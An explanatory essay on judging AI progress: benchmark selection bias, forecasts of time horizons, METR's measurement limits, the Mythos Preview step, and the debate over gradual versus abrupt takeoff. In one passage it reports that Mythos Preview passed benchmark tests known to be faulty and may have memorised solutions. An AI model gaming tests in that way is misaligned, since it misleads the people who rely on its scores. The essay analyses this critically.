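A developer can also create excessive expectations without using extra computing power, by showing its best result. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased, because the highest estimate is probably high partly by luck.

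Imagine that a developer has three equally good versions of a model. Each would score 50% on average, but chance makes any single result either 45% or 55%, with equal probability. The developer announces the highest of the three results. All three come out at 45% only one time in eight, so the announced score is on average

7/8 × 55% + 1/8 × 45% = 53.75%

When outsiders test the winning version again, its average score will be 50%. The announced score was 3.75 points too high, even though every test was run honestly.

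If errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of three equally good options will on average score 0.85 standard deviations above its true level, and the highest-scoring of ten will score 1.54 above. For a score of 75.7% on 100 tasks, one standard deviation is about 4.3 points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would thus exceed its true level by up to 6.6 points on average, and by less if the versions tended to fail on the same tasks. The o3 preview beat the released model by 15 points, so this selection effect can explain at most part of the gap. ARC Prize also published the results for both computing levels it tested.

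The curse probably matters more when a developer chooses which benchmarks to show. Gains can vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.2, for instance, improved far more on ARC-AGI-2 than on SWE-Bench Pro. Suppose a new model gains 5 points on a typical benchmark, with a standard deviation of 4 across benchmarks. The largest of ten gains will then be about 11 points on average. A reader who expects that gain on their own work will probably be disappointed. Repeating the featured test wouldn't expose the problem, because the model did improve that much on that benchmark.

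The curse doesn't apply if a developer chooses its tests in advance and reports all the results, and readers look at the average gain. It can return if readers remember only the best number in the table. An independent test of a model already chosen for release also avoids it, if the tester would have published a bad result too. When xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, Epoch AI kept editorial control and published a score of 2% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The curse is also negligible when the best option leads the others by far more than the likely error.

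Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand:

adjusted estimate = prior expectation + w × (measured value − prior expectation)

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for noisier measurements. If the prior expectation is 5 points, the measured gain is 11 and w is one half, the adjusted estimate is 8. This is the same correction as the one for regression to the mean after an unusually large jump.

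### Satisfaction and the gap

A high expectation can make people less satisfied with the same product. Richard Oliver proposed an influential account of this in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), now known as expectation disconfirmation theory. In a simplified form,

satisfaction = a × expectation + b × (performance − expectation)

The first term allows that people who expect something good may also judge it more kindly. The second measures how far the product exceeded or fell short of their expectation. If b is larger than a, raising expectations without improving the product makes people less satisfied. Oliver surveyed people before and after a flu vaccination campaign and found support for his model. He asked them whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, so the gap was their own judgement rather than a difference between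 two scores.

By this account, o3's 53% on ARC-AGI-1 might have delighted someone who had never heard of the preview and disappointed someone expecting the preview's 87.5%. Nobody seems to have tested the theory on o3's users, and most of them probably didn't follow either score. The theory fits GPT-5 better, since Altman's promise of another leap like GPT-4 reached a much larger audience.

### Who gains from high expectations

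Companies may have reason to keep making inflated promises even if these lead to disappointment. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente argue in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006) that promises about a technology help bring it about by attracting the investors, researchers and partners it needs. A cautious forecast might be more accurate but leave the project without money. Promises also create obligations, and a field that breaks them can lose credibility.

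A developer gains from high expectations while it is raising money, hiring, or persuading customers to wait for its model instead of buying a rival's. On launch day, low expectations help it more because they are easier to beat. Altman's comments on GPT-4.5 fit this pattern. He raised hopes shortly before the release and lowered them at the launch. But the pattern doesn't always hold, since he promised a great deal for GPT-5 right up to its launch.

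Developers also choose what to compare a new model with. Fortune (2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The announcement listed one score for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 as 87.8% shortly after publication, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day, so Astra's apparent lead over Fable depended on when someone read the page. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, but these changes came after publication.

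Companies with these incentives aren't necessarily acting in bad faith. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and real-world use, which are sensible goals for a product. A preview also isn't always better than the release. OpenAI said the harshest early reviewers of GPT-6.2 had received an older version. Exaggeration has become riskier because outsiders can now check some claims within days.

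Commentators, too, have an incentive to make strong claims, because "AI has hit a wall" and "everything has changed" attract more readers than "roughly on trend". A writer known for either view also has a reputation to defend. Benchmark organisations need attention and access to models. ARC Prize announced o3's preview score alongside Altman, planned further benchmarks with OpenAI, and used the announcement to promote its next test. It also published the released model's much lower scores, so those interests evidently didn't stop it from reporting bad news. It is hard to say how much incentives distort coverage in general without comparing many verdicts with later measurements.

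### The hype cycle

People often describe the sequence of promise and disappointment with the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. On this curve, expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover gradually as people learn what the technology is good for.

Researchers have tested the curve only in part, with mixed results. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that their hype took quite different shapes. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed the research and found inconsistent support for the curve. It is hard to test partly because researchers measure expectations in different ways, such as by counting news articles or internet searches, and because it doesn't specify how long each phase should last. Famous examples also tend to be technologies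 that recovered, whereas many others fade after the peak.

After GPT-5's launch, AI seemed to have entered the trough of the hype cycle. Measured capabilities kept rising, but that doesn't refute the cycle, because it describes people's expectations rather than what the technology can do. For the same reason, the cycle can't be used to predict how much better the next model will be.

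## How do forecasters decide what counts as fast or slow progress?

People who call AI progress fast or slow are comparing it with a rate they expected, but they often don't say what that rate was. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published his expectations in July 2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out. He forecast GPT-5's time horizon and named a result that would change his mind, so readers can check both the forecast and what he concluded from the outcome.

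### A forecast with a threshold

Greenblatt had earlier seen good reasons to expect unusually fast progress in 2025. AI companies had begun to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They still used little computing power for it, so they could quickly use far more. OpenAI might not yet have tried hard to apply the method to long programming tasks. Larger pre-training runs might also bring gains, since earlier ones could have gone wrong for more or less random reasons.

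By July he was less confident. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had fallen somewhat short of what these arguments suggested, and he knew of no model that had become much better through pre-training. In the seven months since announcing o3, OpenAI had released nothing substantially better at software engineering, although o3 itself had been available to customers for only three months.

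His median forecast for GPT-5 was a 50% time horizon of 2.75 hours. He started from o3's horizon of 1.5 hours and assumed a doubling every four months, the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5 was due about four months after o3, so one doubling gave 3 hours. He subtracted 15 minutes because Opus 4's results and early reports about GPT-5 made him expect slightly less than the trend. He had first forecast 3.5 hours because he misremembered o3's horizon as 2 hours, so a half-hour error in the baseline added 45 minutes to the forecast.

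His threshold for a large jump was 6 hours, which is two doublings from o3 in the time the trend allowed for one. He thought this was plausible but unlikely, and would have taken it as a sign of fast progress that would probably continue. If GPT-5 fell below the trend, he would see a strong case against reinforcement learning speeding up progress in 2025 and 2026.

METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, which was 28 minutes below Greenblatt's median forecast and far from his threshold. A reader pointed out that the figure would have been 2 hours 41 minutes without spurious failures, 4 minutes below the median.

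### What Greenblatt concluded

Two weeks after the release, Greenblatt revised his longer-range forecasts in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had given a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development without humans by the start of 2029. He lowered that to about 15%, and lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

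By Greenblatt's figures, AI progress in 2025 was faster than in the past but slower than he had hoped. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, so progress was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate. But he had thought an 8-hour horizon by August was quite possible, and the best model had reached little more than two hours. He added that the speed-up might be a one-time bump from o3, with progress since then closer to the old rate. He counted o3 as a 2025 model because he used public release dates, although OpenAI had shown it in December 2024.

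He expected AI's time horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. He then asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month. GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes, and a working month is about 167 hours, so AI would need about 8.6 more doublings. At 170 days each, that takes four years. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that perhaps a 25% chance. Even then, he thought AI would probably need more than another year to take over all research engineering, and three to eighteen months more to take over the rest of AI research.

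A reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research post asked whether he was reading too much into a single model, GPT-5. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or to avoid alarming the public. If so, GPT-5 would be a poor guide to what AI companies could build. Greenblatt replied in the comments that most of his update came from 2025 as a whole, and that GPT-5's release had only prompted him to write it up. He conceded that a different title might have been more accurate.

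### How the window sets the standard

Greenblatt's historical rate covered the years since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the trend on its enlarged task suite and published doubling times for three windows. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these doubling times. The forecasts for GPT-5 start from o3's 121-minute horizon on the same suite and extrapolate over the 113 days between the two releases.

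| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.0 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 3.7 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 4.9 hours |

On this suite, GPT-5's horizon was 3.6 hours, which was ahead of the trend since 2019, about level with the trend since 2023 and well behind the trend since 2024. A forecaster can therefore call the same result fast, on-trend or slow without miscalculating, depending on which trend they use. These comparisons don't test the trends, because GPT-5 is among the models METR used to fit them.

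A short window shows a change in pace sooner, but it contains few models. METR's original paper suggested that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported the idea. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for just the six months up to February 2026, a rate that would mean about 260-fold growth in a year. With the same update, METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 fell only from 196 days to 183.

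A forecaster has a better case for using a short window of recent data if something about AI development changed when the window began. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which is a good reason to give recent data extra weight but a weaker reason to expect the faster rate to last. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power and can no longer grow faster than the rest. Greenblatt's 170 days was a compromise between the faster pace of 2025 and the slower historical one.

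### What followed GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 182 days after GPT-5 came out. METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, compared with 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5. That is 1.75 doublings, or one every 104 days. If horizons had doubled every 170 days, Opus 4.6 would have reached only about 7.5 hours. On these figures, Greenblatt slightly overestimated GPT-5 and then underestimated progress over the following six months.

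The Opus 4.6 figure includes METR's March 2026 correction, but GPT-5's 214 minutes does not. Correcting both would probably make progress look even faster. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the maximum of 20%, the doubling time would be 88 days.

Other doubts about Opus 4.6 matter more, and most would shift the result in the opposite direction. METR (2026) recalculated the model's horizon under several assumptions. The table lists these results and adds the doubling time each implies, with GPT-5's horizon held at 214 minutes.

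| Estimate used for Opus 4.6 | Time horizon | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of METR's interval | 5.3 hours | about 320 days |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours | 180 days |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 166 days |
| Published estimate | 12.0 hours | 104 days |
| Upper end of METR's interval | 66 hours | 43 days |

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, success rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine and sees the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can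 affect the result.

Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time is therefore still compatible with this one comparison, but other evidence makes it look too slow. A January 2026 note for METR (2026), by one of the time-horizon method's main authors, said that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, or one doubling every 106 days. That figure excludes Opus 4.6 but includes the bump from o3. Greenblatt may also have underestimated the speed-up in 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, whereas METR's investigation at Anthropic put the company's rate of improvement at about twice its earlier level.

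Estimates of the pace of progress would have swung widely if forecasters had judged each release separately. In November 2025, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes on the original suite. The step from GPT-5 alone implies a doubling time of more than 400 days, yet METR called the result "on-trend" because it was comparing the model with a trend line. Three months later, Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months before it. That step alone implies a doubling time of two months.

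### How much can one release show?

Forecasters could learn little about the rate of progress from GPT-5 alone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a forecaster is undecided between a doubling every 210 days and one every 120 days. Starting from o3's 1.5 hours, four months of progress would give 2.2 hours on the slower trend and 3.0 hours on the faster one.

METR's estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong by more than the gap between these two forecasts. Its 95% confidence interval on the original suite ran from 68 to 281 minutes, or about two doublings. A 95% interval spans roughly four standard errors, so one standard error is about half a doubling.

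If errors follow a bell curve, the probability of a result falls with the square of its distance from the forecast. The strength of the evidence for the slower trend is then

likelihood ratio = exp((f² − s²) ÷ (2 × e²))

Here s is the distance, in doublings, between the result and the slower forecast, f is the distance between the result and the faster forecast, and e is the standard error. GPT-5's result of 2 hours 17 minutes was 0.04 doublings from the slower forecast and 0.39 from the faster one. With e at 0.5, the ratio is about 1.36. A forecaster who had considered the two trends equally likely should now give the slower one a 58% chance.

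The answer depends on the size of the standard error. Including the uncertainty in o3's own horizon raises it to about 0.7 and lowers the ratio to 1.2. But METR gave both models many of the same tasks, so some of their errors probably cancel out in the comparison. If that halved the standard error from 0.5 to 0.25, the ratio would be 3.4. Which trend the evidence favours also depends on the task suite. GPT-5's gain over o3 is larger on METR's enlarged suite, and the evidence there favours the faster trend by about 1.1 to 1.

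GPT-5 was a much better test of Greenblatt's large jump. If he had expected exactly 6 hours, the result would have been 1.4 doublings too low and would favour even the faster of the two trends over the jump by about 36 to 1.

His revision from 25% to 15% lowers the odds by a factor of 1.9, which is more than GPT-5's evidence about the two ordinary trends could justify. GPT-5 could have justified a cut that large only if it ruled out a jump he had given substantial weight. It is therefore reassuring that he attributed the update to the whole year.

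Forecasters can tell the two trends apart much better by waiting than by arguing about any single model. The forecasts diverge by about one doubling every nine months. With the same standard error of half a doubling, a result after about eleven months that fell exactly on the slower trend would favour that trend by 20 to 1.

### Where time horizons became unreliable

That calculation assumes the measurement error stays the same, but the error grew in 2026. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. No task in its suite is longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

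With so few failures on long tasks, results on very short ones start to affect the estimate. METR fits a curve on which a strong model almost never fails a trivial task. When the model does fail one, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, and the 50% point moves towards longer tasks. METR tested this by redoing the calculation as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. The time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was better than the real one.

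The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks without a successful human attempt, it relied on estimates, 80% of which are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

Most of these problems have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes the uncertainty in human times throughout its analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because such errors mostly shift all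 the models' horizons together. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that might affect the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, those tasks would look too short, and the strongest models' horizons would be too low compared with the rest.

METR added the warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, together with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. From then on, forecasters couldn't use the suite to tell whether the best models were ahead of or behind the trend. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design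 new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

Some critics reject the measure altogether. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because software can score all of them and none involves working with other people or AI agents. He also thinks the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people, and that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He is right that nobody can infer that from a time horizon. But METR gives every model the same tasks, so the graph can still show whether progress on this kind of work is speeding up or slowing down.

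### Stating the standard before the release

Greenblatt avoided many arguments by publishing his baseline, rate and threshold before GPT-5 came out. He left out one thing, since he described his uncertainty only as "pretty wide". A complete forecast would contain the following:

1. The baseline, with its measured value and the version of the test. Greenblatt's slip over o3's horizon shows why the value belongs in the forecast, where readers can correct it.
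2. The expected rate of progress and the window it comes from.
3. The time between the baseline's release and the new model's. If the new model comes out late, the forecaster recalculates the expected value for the new date.
4. The spread of likely results, which should cover both measurement error and real differences between releases.
5. The results that would change the forecaster's mind, and by how much.

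For GPT-5, a forecaster could have started from o3's time horizon of 1.5 hours, allowed for a doubling time between 120 and 210 days, and arrived at a median of about 2.6 hours. Measurement error is about half a doubling. If real differences between releases add another half a doubling of uncertainty, the total is about 0.7 doublings, because independent errors add as squares (0.5² + 0.5² ≈ 0.7²). That gives an 80% chance of a result between 1.4 and 4.8 hours, a range similar to the one Peter Wildeford published at the time.

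On this forecast, a model on the ordinary trend would have had about a 4% chance of exceeding Greenblatt's 6 hours. An equally surprising low result would have been 1.1 hours, which is less than o3's horizon, and OpenAI would have been very unlikely to release a model that weak as GPT-5. A single release four months after the baseline can therefore reveal a jump but not a slowdown. Greenblatt made much the same point beforehand, noting that a 2-hour horizon is hard to tell from a 3-hour one.

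Forecasters should also name several measures, because any one of them can mislead. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can strictly call a step big or small. Agreement between measures doesn't solve that problem, but it makes a verdict less dependent on the quirks of one test. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of earlier data and might have missed a change.

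Records of real work are also useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, their 50% horizon must have roughly doubled in seven months or less, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

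Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence of much slower progress. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for faulty tools and impossible tasks. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a task length 33 times as long, and he finds that this gap widened between June and October. Both readings are defensible, and a forecaster who had chosen a success rate in advance would know which to use.

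The best models exceed METR's 16-hour limit, so the ECI is a natural choice for forecasting the next release, but its error is also large. The interval for GPT-5 is 9 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, or two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If the rate halved, the best score would take about eight months to fall two standard errors below the old trend. To detect a slowdown, a forecaster should therefore pick a date at least that far ahead and judge whichever model is best by then.

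## When has a step been larger than expected?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave access only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. By Anthropic's own figures, the model was about five months ahead of trend. Outsiders disagreed about whether this was a large step for AI in general or only for Anthropic.

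### Five months ahead on Anthropic's index

Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was ahead by about five months of progress at that rate. The AECI uses Epoch AI's fitting method but adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

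The difference is larger when measured as a step. Opus 4.6 had come out 61 days earlier, and the expected gain over that time was 2.3 points. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos Preview gained about 8 points, three and a half times as much as expected.

Anthropic also estimated how much its rate of progress had changed. It split its record-setting models into an earlier and a later group, fitted a line to each group, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried the split at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide because the later line is fitted to very few models. With the split at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain.

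### About one month ahead on public benchmarks

Critics could check this only roughly, because Epoch AI had no ECI score for Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* estimates the score from published results on benchmarks that Epoch AI uses. The estimate is 160.35, which is about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. A second estimate, which replaces one questionable benchmark and adds a few others, is 161.5, or two months ahead.

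Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Anthropic's line includes only its own models, while the public trend follows the best model from any company. Opus 4.6 had a public score of 155.2, about 1.5 points below that trend, so part of the estimated step of about 5 points to Mythos Preview was catching up with competitors. The step was still twice the normal gain for two months.

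The choice of release date also affects the size of a model's lead. *How good is Mythos?* notes that it dates other models by when the public could use them, but Mythos Preview by its announcement. A one-month lead disappears if the public has to wait a month longer, but a five-month lead is harder to explain this way because Anthropic released a slightly stronger model for general use only two months later.

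Some individual scores also look too good. Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend. But OpenAI had audited some of the 500 problems in February and found 82 faulty ones, with tests that reject correct solutions or check for things that aren't in the problem description. Even if Mythos Preview solved every other problem, it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered solutions from its training data, though Anthropic denies that memorisation was the main reason for the improvement.

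### A clearer jump in hacking

The evidence for a large step is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead.

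*How good is Mythos?* had earlier put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead in cybersecurity and level with GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons used scores from an unfinished version of the model, and that version was close to GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested the version that Anthropic's partners had received. That version completed the harder of the institute's two simulated network attacks in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. In *How good is Mythos?*, the strongest evidence against a jump was an on-trend score on the CyberGym benchmark, which Epoch AI considers essentially saturated. Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark for the same reason.

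Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. It's less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new ones. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they may have found more because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview improved mainly at judging which ones were real and serious.

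### A single jump or a faster trend?

If Anthropic's progress has permanently sped up, each new record should be further above the old trend line than the last. If Mythos Preview owed its lead to a single advance, later records should stay a fixed distance above that line.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that the new release was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the old trend line, well within the margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi took this as evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was a larger model, while models of the usual size were still on trend. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 didn't surpass Mythos Preview either.

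The next model to set a record, Mythos 5, followed on 9 June. Anthropic scored it at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview after recalculating the index. The gain of 2.4 points in 63 days was almost exactly the gain expected from the old line. Anthropic concluded that the line had shifted upwards once and was rising at its old rate. METR also tested Mythos 5 and found its results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. The 2.4-point gain is weaker evidence for the old rate than it looks, because each score is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction and a doubled rate would have produced a gain of only 4.7 points.

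In July, Opus 5 made thezvi's explanation less convincing. Anthropic scored it at 162.1, level with Mythos 5, although it belongs to the smaller class of models. The best score had risen by 3.2 points in the 108 days since Mythos Preview, slightly less than the 4.0 expected from the old trend line, so there was still no sign of a faster trend. But a model no longer had to be in the larger class to have the advantage. Anthropic may have applied the same advance to both classes, or used its larger model to train the smaller one. Anthropic calls the picture "not conclusive".

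Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's jump to human research rather than to AI speeding up its own development. It interviewed the people involved, but says it can't publish the details. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that research also depends on computing power, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If the pace of progress grows as a power of productivity, a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast GPT-5's time horizon, put the speedup at about 1.75 times.

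Anthropic's *System Card* (autumn 2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the model's effect on the company's research is in line with current trends. Anthropic's *System Card* (autumn 2026) for Opus 5.5 rates that model at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research and reports no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The size of this step varied a lot between tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable's score rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on a programming benchmark and from 27.6% to 64.9% on one that tests control of a simulated robot.

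thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects Anthropic's verdict that the new model still doesn't accelerate AI research dramatically. He points to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, though it concerned a different internal model of similar ability. The jump in April can't fully explain that estimate. Adding 5.8 points to a normal year's 13.6 makes the year's progress 1.4 times as large, which is near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3. If the two measures are comparable, Anthropic's progress probably did speed up by the autumn, but the evidence for this comes from METR's investigation, not from Mythos Preview.

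### From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even more abruptly. Its interactive puzzles come without instructions, but people can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that shows a model the puzzle and passes on its moves. This harness is the same for every company. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with ARC Prize's "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 32.5 points between Opus 5's 30.2% and Astra's 62.7%. Someone who compared Opus 5's 30.2% with Astra's 99.9% would therefore credit the model with a gain that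 came largely from the harness. The higher score is still real, and customers who can use the same features may benefit.

The scoring also makes jumps look bigger. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many moves as a person gets 1% for that level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. So a model can improve a lot before its score rises much above zero.

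Nobody can say how far these scores were ahead of trend, because the benchmark was less than six months old and had no earlier trend.

### How often do technologies jump?

For a base rate, forecasters can look at other technologies. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps, including the height of buildings, the size of ships and the power of explosives. Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

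size of jump = (new record − value predicted by the trend) ÷ progress per year

This is the same calculation that puts Mythos Preview five months ahead. AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity if it equaled at least 10 years of progress, and as a large discontinuity if it equaled more than 100. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump remarkable.

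AI Impacts found ten events that clearly moved some measure of technology ahead by more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and five more that clearly moved one ahead by 10 to 100 years. For example, the first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy for their weight as TNT. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time needed to send a short message across the ocean from days to minutes or hours. In 1987, physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any known before. Another 48 events looked like similar jumps, but the earlier trends were too unclear to be sure.

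About 32% of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as an upper limit because it deliberately looked for trends that might contain one. The trends had about one such discontinuity per thousand years, averaged over their full length.

No AI model comes close to these thresholds. At 14 ECI points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, almost six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Even the record steps to o1-preview and o1 were each equal to only about five months of progress. But measuring jumps in years suits slow-moving technologies better than AI. A model three years ahead of trend would shock the whole field, yet AI Impacts wouldn't count it. The study shows that jumps of a century or more happen, but rarely, and it can't be used to estimate how often AI will get a few months ahead of its trend.

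### Christiano and Yudkowsky

AI researchers have argued for years about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a "slow takeoff", although this growth would be far faster than any in history.

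His main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. If the better system could transform the economy, the worse one would already be very valuable, so companies would compete to build it and investors would fund it. By the time the better system appears, its predecessors will have already changed the world. Large jumps should therefore be rare in anything that many people are trying hard to improve. The Paris Gun, one of AI Impacts' ten events, fits this argument well. It sent shells higher than any earlier human-made object, but the German army built it to bombard Paris, not to set altitude records.

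Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees. He debated Christiano at length in late 2021, and the institute published the exchange. Yudkowsky accepts that some measures of AI progress, such as a language model's loss, may improve smoothly. He argues that nobody knows how to translate these measures into the abilities that matter, so a smooth curve gives little warning. His favourite example is human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and similar in structure, but only humans have gone to the Moon. He also doubts that companies and investors pursue every good idea as soon as it becomes feasible, so one group could get far ahead with a method that others had neglected.

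Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear suddenly, whereas AI companies train their models to be useful at every stage. The disagreement is mainly about how much usefulness depends on a few key abilities. If a nearly complete set of abilities is worth almost as much as the full set, people will notice and pay for each improvement. But they may see little change until the last ability arrives if most of the value depends on it.

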